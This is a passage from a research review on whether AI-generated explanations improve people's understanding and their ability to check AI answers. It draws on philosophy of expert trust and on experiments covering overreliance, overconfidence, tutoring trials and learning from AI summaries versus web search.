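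Designers have taken up the idea cautiously. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations* recommends explanations that make checking easier, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledged that few techniques available to developers produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do, and suggested that developers may need to build some.

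### Readers who lack the knowledge to check

Almost anyone can see that a route crosses a wall, but many AI answers concern subjects the reader knows little about. Fok and Weld accept that people can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognise a correct one. They draw on work by the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos on when one group member can convince the others of a right answer. The others must be able to recognise the solution, even if they could not solve the problem themselves.

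The trainee teachers who could not follow the integrals in an AI solution did not meet this condition. In the model, they have almost no chance of finding an error in those steps, so they gain almost nothing by checking, whether a correct answer earns 25 cents or 25 dollars. The model can therefore describe such readers, but neither higher pay nor a shorter explanation would help them. They would need an explanation that taught them the missing mathematics, or another check they could carry out.

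Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to decide from short biographies whether someone was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's guess, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The researchers classed a biography as hard if people who judged it without the AI disagreed about the answer. On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong guesses. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI's guess against.

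The evidence is modest, because it rests on 14 biographies and the change with difficulty was only just statistically significant. It also seems to conflict with the maze studies, where explanations helped most on the hardest tasks, but the two kinds of task are hard for different reasons. A hard maze takes a long search, though everyone knows what a valid route looks like, while a hard biography is quick to read but fits several professions. An explanation may therefore help most when readers could recognise a right answer but would need a lot of work to find it. Zhang and colleagues think many real decisions, such as diagnoses from medical images, are more like the biographies.

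They consider their result consistent with Fok and Weld's theory, but the benefit on easy biographies does not quite fit it. People who could already tell a surgeon from a psychologist did not need highlighted words to verify the guess. The highlights may simply have led them to reread the text.

### Readers who misjudge how well they have checked

People can weigh effort against gain sensibly and still choose badly if their estimates are wrong. In the invented example, a reader who thinks the AI is right 95% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time, will value a check at under 0.9 cents instead of 3.5 and skip it too often. Another reader may believe that a quick look catches 70% of errors when it catches 10%. This reader takes the quick look, feels finished, and never makes the slower check that would have worked.

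A fluent explanation could cause either mistake by making people feel that they understand, so the cost-benefit model is compatible with the view that AI explanations create false understanding. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes sources, which make an answer easier to check, from explanations, which may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people given AI explanations checked answers faster and stayed confident, but caught fewer wrong answers. The explanations would have looked successful if only checking time had been measured.

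Long arguments make it easier to mistake a partial check for a full one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that readers can check some parts of a scientific paper by skimming, but have to work through the logic of others. Someone who has done only the quick checks may feel that they have checked the whole paper.

People may also be poor at noticing how an AI influences them. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they had thought about the AI's wrong guesses, their answers barely varied with difficulty or highlighting, although their choices did. Practice with feedback might correct this. The maze participants got some practice of this kind in training, when they learned which of their answers were right, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may not find out for years whether the answer was wrong.

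## The case for relying on AI without understanding it yourself

Most people don't understand tax law, and they are usually right to take an accountant's word for it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule and cannot check the answer is in much the same position. According to the third view of AI explanations, people can often rely on an AI system in the same way, and how often it is right matters more than whether they understand its answer.

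### Believing what only others understand

The philosopher John Hardwig made the general argument in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He lists things he believed without the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could have investigated any one of these beliefs, but not all of them. He argues that people have good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. A patient can therefore rationally believe a diagnosis even if she could not carry out the tests, judge the results or follow the doctor's reasoning. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

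Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places analysed it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it or fully understanding it, or only the group knows it.

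He also thinks a layperson who raises an objection should let the expert judge it, even if it still seems good to them afterwards. But he says people may refuse to defer if they have reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues, and that they should suspend judgement, if they can, when the best experts disagree.

If Hardwig is right, mistaking experts' understanding for your own may do little harm. Sloman and Rabb's participants rated their own understanding of a glowing rock higher when scientists understood it, probably wrongly. But they could still have been right to believe what the scientists said about the rock. Their mistake would matter if they tried to use the understanding they lacked, for instance to teach someone else or overrule the scientists.

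In *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2016) defends a more extreme position. He imagines a man, Ted, who learns about the world from online sources, knows nothing about how good they are, and is as likely to believe them when they are wrong as when they are right. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that this is not a problem in itself, because Ted will avoid false beliefs as long as his sources are reliable. Schools protect pupils in this way by choosing competent teachers and accurate textbooks. Improving the sources may also be easier than improving Ted, since people barely beat chance at detecting lies, and he would need a lot of knowledge to judge whether a source is competent. If his sources are already reliable, investigating them could only confirm that he should keep trusting them or lead him to stop when he shouldn't.

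This argument assumes that all that matters is having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. A person could believe every correct statement in a physics book and still be unable to solve a new problem. That is a serious problem for a physics student, but not for someone who only wants to know whether two medicines are safe to take together.

Most people who use AI also know more about their source than Ted does. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objects to Hardwig's later description of trust in experts as blind, because laypeople can have evidence about the expert. If a stranger states a sophisticated mathematical result, it matters whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old, and a listener can know which without being able to prove the result. Similarly, someone could learn how often a chatbot gets tax questions right without learning tax law. *When Reasoning looks like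 Hidden Understanding* (2026) makes the related point that people can legitimately trust calculators because they know well enough what calculators can and cannot do.

### Why error rates matter

The harm to uncritical readers depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In an invented example, a reader accepts 75% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so they are rather poor at telling the two apart. The table shows what happens to 2,000 answers from each of two AI systems.

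| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 750 | 1,425 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 600 | 60 |
| Right answers rejected | 250 | 475 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 400 | 40 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 44% | 4% |

The reader is equally bad at spotting errors with either system, but ends up with far fewer false beliefs when using the better one. With the better system, the reader rejects about 12 right answers for every wrong one. If the reader accepted every answer instead, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise only from 4% to 5%.

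According to what philosophers call the track-record argument, if a source reliably does better than you, you will be right most often by adopting its verdicts outright, because mixing in your own judgement risks making you less accurate. Lange (2025) explains this argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI* but does not accept its conclusion for AI without conditions.

Many experiments on how people respond to AI errors use AI that is wrong about half the time, because researchers need plenty of errors to study. These experiments measure how vulnerable people are when the AI is wrong, not how often it misleads them in ordinary use, which also depends on how often it is wrong there.

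### Shaw and Nave's experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant tried seven problems on which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer about half the time and the right answer otherwise, in both cases with a short justification.

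In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without the chatbot.

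Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it includes problems on which people never consulted the chatbot.

The same figures also support relying on AI. Overall, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the problems, slightly more than people without it, even though its advice was wrong half the time. If it had been right 95% of the time and they had behaved the same way, they would have solved about 69%. However, these problems favour the chatbot because people find them unusually hard to solve alone. People who could already solve most of the problems would gain less from good advice and lose more from bad advice.

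The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. They were right 33% of the time when they had to solve a problem alone. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice during the session solved 71% of the problems when it was set to be right, but only 12% when it was set to be wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants who got neither the payments nor the feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% versus 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But when the chatbot was set to be wrong, they still solved only 45.5% of the problems, well below the 64.2% they solved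 without it.

Shaw and Nave gave participants payment and feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. Payment may have made participants think harder. Feedback gave them the kind of evidence about a source that Goldman has in mind, and without it they had little reason to suspect that the chatbot was wrong half the time.

Shaw and Nave do not think deferring to AI is inherently irrational. They say it may even be the best choice where an AI system is statistically more accurate than people. But they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

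### Noticing signs of error

Even on Hardwig's view, relying on a source is reasonable only if people stop when they have good evidence against it. Lange turns this into a rule for AI. People should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage over them, but hold back in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which developers have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
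- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

A user can often apply the first three tests without understanding the answer. In 2025, Lange thought that few AI systems met the standard for default trust, which requires ongoing reliability checks and some way for users to detect problems, but that some narrow medical imaging systems came close.

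AI systems may give users fewer signs of uncertainty than human experts do. An accountant who is unsure may hesitate or recommend a colleague. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw says that AI sounds confident and rarely indicates that a subject is outside its area. Asking a second AI system is only a partial remedy, because both may make the same mistake. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when the AI systems agreed on the wrong answer. The same teams also sometimes relied on AI too little, failing to adopt correct advice on 3.9% of the occasions when it could have helped.

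People can also be guided by their own doubts, but AI advice seems to weaken these. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let people decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of that experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

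Unpaid participants with AI access answered about 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, and those without it at 30.

Some later participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing if they declined to answer. When every question came with a reminder of these rules, people with AI declined 8% of the time and were right 16% of the time. Those without it declined 41% of the time and were right 27% of the time. These averages imply a loss of about 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it. AI advice reduced declining by about as much when it appeared automatically.

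Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" cannot reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. This seems too strong, because participants did not know how bad the advice was, and someone with a source that is usually right should say "I don't know" less often. The fall in correct answers is more troubling, because it means some people gave up answers they would have got right alone. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, few will be misled on any given day, but they will have lost a warning that would be useful when the AI is wrong.

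### People who have to correct the AI

An ordinary user may be content if only 4% of the answers they accept are wrong, but someone whose job is to catch those errors cannot be. In the invented illustration, the reader misses 60 of the better system's 100 errors. Accepting everything would raise the share of correct decisions from 73% to 95%, but the reader would catch no errors, so an employer could save the cost of the review.

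Experiments with frequent errors are therefore more relevant to reviewers than to ordinary users. Even reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors at work than in these experiments, because people who rarely encounter an error have less reason to look for one.

The case for relying on AI also depends on people who examine the evidence themselves. Hardwig says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that not everyone can be like Ted, since some people have to do the inquiry that others rely on. If Ted's source is an AI system, someone has to find out whether it is reliable without simply trusting its output.

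Lange warns that experts who keep deferring to AI may lose the skill they need to challenge it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that doctors may perform worse without AI after they get used to working with it. The study was observational, so other changes in the doctors' work could have contributed.

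## Does feeling that you understand match what you can do?

People who only want a right answer can often manage without understanding it, but students, teachers and reviewers usually need to understand it and to have a fair idea of how well they do. If AI explanations create false understanding, readers should feel that they understand more but do little better on a test. Several experiments bear on this, some testing whether people understand the AI system itself and others whether they understand the subject it explained.

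### Understanding the AI system

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reports a test run before chatbots were common. Participants played private lenders on a lending website. A table listed 16 loan requests, with each applicant's details and an AI system's estimate of their risk of missing a payment. Coloured shading showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the estimate. For example, having three or more dependants took 7 percentage points off one applicant's starting value of 32%. Participants could load more requests, or make up an applicant and see what the system predicted.

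Participants had to work out from these single cases how the system behaved in general. Forty people did this on a video call with a researcher, and 107 online workers did it alone. Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's method of asking people to rate their understanding, explain, and rate it again. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Rating given after | With a researcher (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
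|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI's estimates without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, people predicted which of five ranges the system's estimate for a new applicant would fall into, and in the other two they picked the riskiest or safest of three applicants. Guessing would get about 1.9 right on average. People on the video calls averaged 2.85 and the online workers 2.66, so they had learned something about the system, but not much.

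The online workers felt they understood the system fairly well before they saw any explanation, and the explanations raised their ratings further. But nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so the study can't show whether people's ability to predict the system also rose.

It also gives only partial support for an illusion of explanatory depth. Writing an explanation clearly lowered the ratings given by people on the video calls, as it did with zippers, but not those given by the online workers, who spent less time on it. The online workers lowered their ratings only after they saw their results, and anyone might do that after learning that they got fewer than three of eight questions right. The rating scale also makes the size of the illusion hard to judge. A rating of 4 meant understanding which details mattered more than others, and someone could understand that and still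 put an applicant in the wrong range.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested a language model's explanations of its own answers. They showed 28 people a yes/no question, the answer from GPT-4 (an older OpenAI model) and a follow-up question. If the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the follow-up might be about a sports car. People predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, whether or not they agreed with it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

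With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This is close to what the false-understanding view predicts. People would get half of the predictions right by guessing, and someone whose confidence is above 4 presumably expects to do much better than 63%.

The explanations did help with some kinds of questions. When the follow-up question added relevant background facts, explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When it reversed an assumption in the first question, they raised accuracy from 36% to 40%, which is still worse than guessing. People did best when an explanation contained a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up. Sometimes a plausible detail misled them. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant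 wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

Hong and Roth read their results more favourably, concluding that explanations help people anticipate what a model will do. They describe the gains in accuracy as modest and uneven, which seems fair. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the extra confidence. The 28 participants were also too few to rule out a somewhat larger gain in accuracy, or no gain at all.

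### What ratings alone leave out

Without the accuracy figures, Hong and Roth's results would have looked like a clear success for the explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, November 2026), a larger study, reports only ratings. Its 128 participants saw seven charts of the kinds that engineers use to show what drives a model's predictions, on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. They saw each chart once by itself and once with a text explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and then rated how far they agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works".

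The average rating of felt understanding was 3.61 out of 5 for the charts alone and 3.96 with the text. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People whose felt understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, and this link could account statistically for nearly all of the increase in trust.

These ratings would rise if the text taught people to read the charts, but they would also rise if it only made the charts seem less intimidating. Some details make the second explanation plausible. The text about circuit boards included the claim that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which gives people a reason to trust the system but doesn't help them understand how it works. People also spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, and this difference could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them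 time on the chart.

In an earlier run with 63 other people, GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote the explanations. People's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.43 points, compared with 0.35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ratings closely followed the quality of an explanation, we would expect the newer model to produce the larger rise. The difference may be chance, but it gives no sign that better explanations led to higher ratings.

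Truss and colleagues could have distinguished these possibilities with a test. They could have shown people a new loan applicant and asked what the model would predict, or which change to the application would affect the prediction most. They could also have included a chart showing that a model was flawed, for instance because it classified circuit boards by the background of the photograph. Anyone who understood that chart should trust the model less, so a rise in trust would have suggested that people had misunderstood it.

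### Understanding the subject

People usually ask chatbots to explain a subject, such as volcanoes, rather than how the chatbot works. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment on such explanations with 102 university students. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group first asked a custom version of ChatGPT for explanations, which the researchers had fixed in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received none.

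The students who used the chatbot had the largest gap between how well they expected to do and how well they thought they had done. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of students who received the texts directly.

Both groups read the same words, so the difference between them must come from how students got the texts, not from the facts, length or fluency of the writing. The cause could be asking the questions, reading in a chat window, or thinking of the texts as something an AI could supply again. The result resembles Eliseev and Marsh's finding that searching for an explanation makes people more confident than simply reading it, but here the more confident students also did worse. Nobody received only a bare answer, so the comparison can't show whether either group would have been better off with one.

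A chatbot's design may also matter. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to a standard chatbot or one of three versions meant to make them think harder. One encouraged people to explain the material to themselves, framed as a conversation with a more knowledgeable future self, another quizzed them on opposing points, and the third gave guided hints. Everyone studied a university-level concept and worked on a puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their own understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

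On the concept, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3, the lowest of the four groups. The self-explanation group gave themselves a lower rating, 4.32, and scored 2.36. If both scales run from 0 to 100, the standard chatbot's users rated themselves at 91 and scored 63, while the self-explanation group rated themselves at 83 and scored 79. (This assumes that someone who chooses the top rating expects full marks, which may be too strict.)

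The group that got guided hints scored highest on the puzzle, about 45% above the standard chatbot group's 1.40 out of 4. After a correction for the number of comparisons, this was the only clear difference in marks between the standard chatbot and any other version. The self-explanation group's better mark on the concept could be due to chance. So the evidence that hints improve learning is stronger than the evidence that self-explanation does, although the self-explanation group judged itself most accurately.

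All four groups used a chatbot, so Eleftheriou and colleagues can't show that the standard chatbot caused the overconfidence. People may overrate their grasp of a new concept just as much after reading a textbook. But the comparison suggests that a chatbot's usual way of answering could be improved.

### AI summaries and web links

People who learn from AI sometimes notice that they have learned less. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people in total. In a typical one, participants learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT or a Google search, then wrote advice to a friend.

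Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, reports that people who used ChatGPT or similar tools felt they had learned less than people who used web search. The advice they wrote was also shorter and more generic, and contained fewer facts. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 readers who did not know where the advice came from found it less helpful and less trustworthy than advice based on web searches, and were less willing to follow it.

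*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,979 people each typed one query and received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. People who read the summary learned less, so the difference is not due only to web searches turning up a wider range of information. The difference remained in another experiment that used Google for both groups and compared ordinary search results with AI Overviews. Adding live web links to an AI summary did not remove it either, because people who had read the summary had little motivation to open the sources.

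In these experiments, the people who felt they had learned less, those given AI summaries, also performed worse. This counts against the idea that AI summaries always make people feel they know more. Both groups may still have overrated what they had learned. Fisher and his colleagues found that searching the web raises people's confidence, so the web users' ratings may have been inflated too.

The advice is also an imperfect test of what people knew. Those who had used AI spent less time writing it, and their pay did not depend on its quality, so some may have known more than they wrote. The studies also measured different feelings. Melumad and Yun asked people how much they had learned, while the 102 students predicted how well they could explain something. Someone who has read a neat summary might feel both that there was little to learn and that they could now explain all of it.

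### Tutoring that raised test scores

In several classroom trials, students who worked with AI did better on later tests. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the classes in each grade at each school to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in about half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their usual lessons. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, developed and ran the tests at the start and end.

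Students in the Gemini classes gained an extra 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error is 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be small or quite large. Students who started out stronger in mathematics gained more. Based on the reported figures, a student who began one standard deviation below average would gain only about an extra 0.06 standard deviations.

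These students worked in pairs, and their teachers set the goals and led a class discussion afterwards. The trial used a Gemini feature called Guided Learning, which asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, adds that the share of students' queries aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last, while the share seeking solutions fell from 25% to 10%. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the teaching and the AI, and can't separate out the effect of Gemini's explanations.

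*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations in classes where instructors had designed their own AI tools. The researchers measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, which students took without AI. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, also found that university students who prepared for an exam with an AI tutor learned more than those who had only a textbook. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test.

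*More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than those who studied in traditional ways, but scored lower on a test.

An average over many studies hides this variation. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of learning aids based on language models, with 955 learners in total. Knowledge test scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But the trials differed so much that the effect in a new trial could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

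### What separates these results

The best candidate explanation is how much of the thinking the AI leaves to the learner. Gemini mostly asked questions in Sierra Leone, and hints worked better than direct answers in Eleftheriou and colleagues' puzzle. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, the AI had already selected and combined the information. A student who has to answer the next question also finds out quickly when an idea doesn't work, but someone who reads a finished summary may not. This fits Keil's suggestion that people overrate their explanations partly because they seldom have to give any.

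Having to solve problems probably isn't the only thing that affects how well students do. In the 102-student experiment, neither group had to solve anything, yet the students who used the chatbot did worse. Feeling engaged isn't enough to ensure better results, since the undergraduates who used ChatGPT felt more engaged but scored lower.

The effect of an AI explanation also depends on what it is compared with, since the same explanation could be better than a poor lesson and worse than an hour of careful reading. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, Gemini replaced some ordinary lessons. Melumad and Yun compared AI summaries with a web search that required people to read and combine several sources.

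The tutoring trials rule out the strongest version of the false-understanding view, that AI explanations never improve what people can do. But people's sense of understanding could still rise faster than their test scores, as a weaker version holds. A student in Sierra Leone could have learned a good deal of mathematics and still have overestimated how much, and higher test scores wouldn't reveal this. Walker and Vorvoreanu (2025), who reviewed research on AI and learning at Microsoft, treat such overestimation as a separate problem and recommend that designers help students judge their own progress more accurately.

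### What a decisive study would measure

The studies that measured both how well people felt they understood and how well they performed were mostly small, and the large trials mainly measured performance. A better experiment would ask every participant to estimate their performance in the same units as the test. For example, participants could predict how many of ten new problems they will solve unaided, then try to solve them.

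In an invented example, people who see only an AI's answer expect to solve five problems and solve four, while people who also see an explanation expect to solve eight and solve six. The explanation raises scores by half but doubles the overestimate, from one problem to two. Researchers who measured only scores or only the overestimate would miss either the harm or the benefit. Whether the explanation is worth giving depends on what people do next. A student who keeps practising has probably gained, but a reviewer who stops checking two problems too early may not have.

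Averages can also mislead here. If half of a group expects to solve eight problems but solves four, and the other half expects to solve four but solves eight, the group's average prediction matches its average score even though everyone is wrong. Researchers would therefore need to check whether the people who expect to do best actually do best.

To find out what causes any gap, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. Some participants could get a full explanation from a chatbot and others the same text on a plain page, as in the 102-student experiment. A third group could get hints from the same model, and everyone would have equal time. Testing people again a week later would show how much of their understanding lasts once the explanation is no longer fresh in mind. Researchers could also show some participants their first results and see whether this helps them predict their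 second results more accurately. If it does, regular self-testing might correct the illusion without any change to the explanations.

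## Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Tests of understanding don't settle whether explanations help people reject wrong answers, because a reader can overrate how well they understand a chatbot's answer and still notice that it is wrong, or feel confused and accept it anyway. If the false-understanding view is right, explanations should only make people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. If explanations instead make answers easier to check, at least some kinds should reduce overreliance, as marking the route did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. Most experiments on this question use AI that is wrong far more often than current systems.

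### When people and AI are equally accurate

By 2021, several experiments seemed to show that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that in almost all of them, the AI alone would have done better than the people it advised. For example, when Lai and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI system's help, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. In a task like that, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that persuades without informing, so the improvement doesn't show that people got better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

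Bansal and colleagues picked questions on which people and AI were about equally accurate. On such questions, people gain little by simply following the AI, and the two together can do better than either alone only if the person corrects some of the AI's mistakes. More than 1,600 people took part, in three tasks. In two of them, people decided whether each of 50 reviews, either of beers or of books, was mostly positive or mostly negative. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly, and people in pilot tests judged 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. The third task was 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI got 65% of these right and people got 67%. Participants earned more for right answers and learned after each answer whether it was right.

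Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and some people saw nothing else. The others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the system highlighted the words that counted most for the recommended answer, or for both answers. The law school questions needed written arguments, which no software could produce well enough at the time, so the researchers supplied them. They took the arguments for right answers from an exam-preparation book and shortened them, and they made up arguments in the same style for wrong answers.

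In the beer review task, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. When the reasons for the recommended answer were also highlighted, they were right 88% of the time. In the other two tasks, people with AI help also did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't significantly improve on showing just the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks.

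On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so accepting its right recommendations one percentage point more often offsets accepting its wrong ones about five points more often.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explaining its answer made people about 5% more accurate than showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this may be because people working alone got most of these reviews right, so they noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to trust it less. The tasks also differed in other ways.

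They also tried explaining both answers, but only when the AI was unsure. People followed its unsure recommendations less often, as the researchers had hoped, but did not become more accurate overall. Someone who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer, and this design did not warn people when the AI was confident but wrong.

Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. The researchers classified a sample of 409 comments about how participants had used the AI's information. In 138, people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning, and 29 described using them to read faster.

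### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The AI in those experiments was a small classifier, and people had written the longer explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used explanations that ChatGPT had written. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. With each question they saw a reply from "Theta", an invented AI system. The reply was either right or wrong, came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and came with or without links to three web pages as sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, and nobody learned whether an answer was right.

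| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Would ask a follow-up (right answers) | Would ask a follow-up (wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

When Theta gave no sources, an explanation raised agreement with its right answers by 11 percentage points and with its wrong answers by almost 5. The explanation also raised people's average confidence in their final answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

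When answers came with an explanation, the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell by more than half, whether the answer was right or wrong. Ylikoski worried that a false feeling of understanding makes people stop checking too soon, and this result comes close to showing that it does. Part of the drop has another cause, since some people who saw a bare answer only wanted reasons or sources. But such requests made up just 28.5% of the 200 follow-up questions that Kim and colleagues classified. Most of the rest asked for related facts, and 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement.

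People who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers wrote 32 questions from children's books of strange facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. They wanted people to need Theta's help, but on such questions the wrong answer usually sounds more plausible. Many participants who agreed with a wrong answer probably believed it already, so the 78.2% overstates Theta's influence. That high figure also left less room for an explanation to raise agreement. The larger rise for right answers therefore doesn't show that explanations are more persuasive when the answer is right, and the rise for wrong answers might not be as small on ordinary questions.

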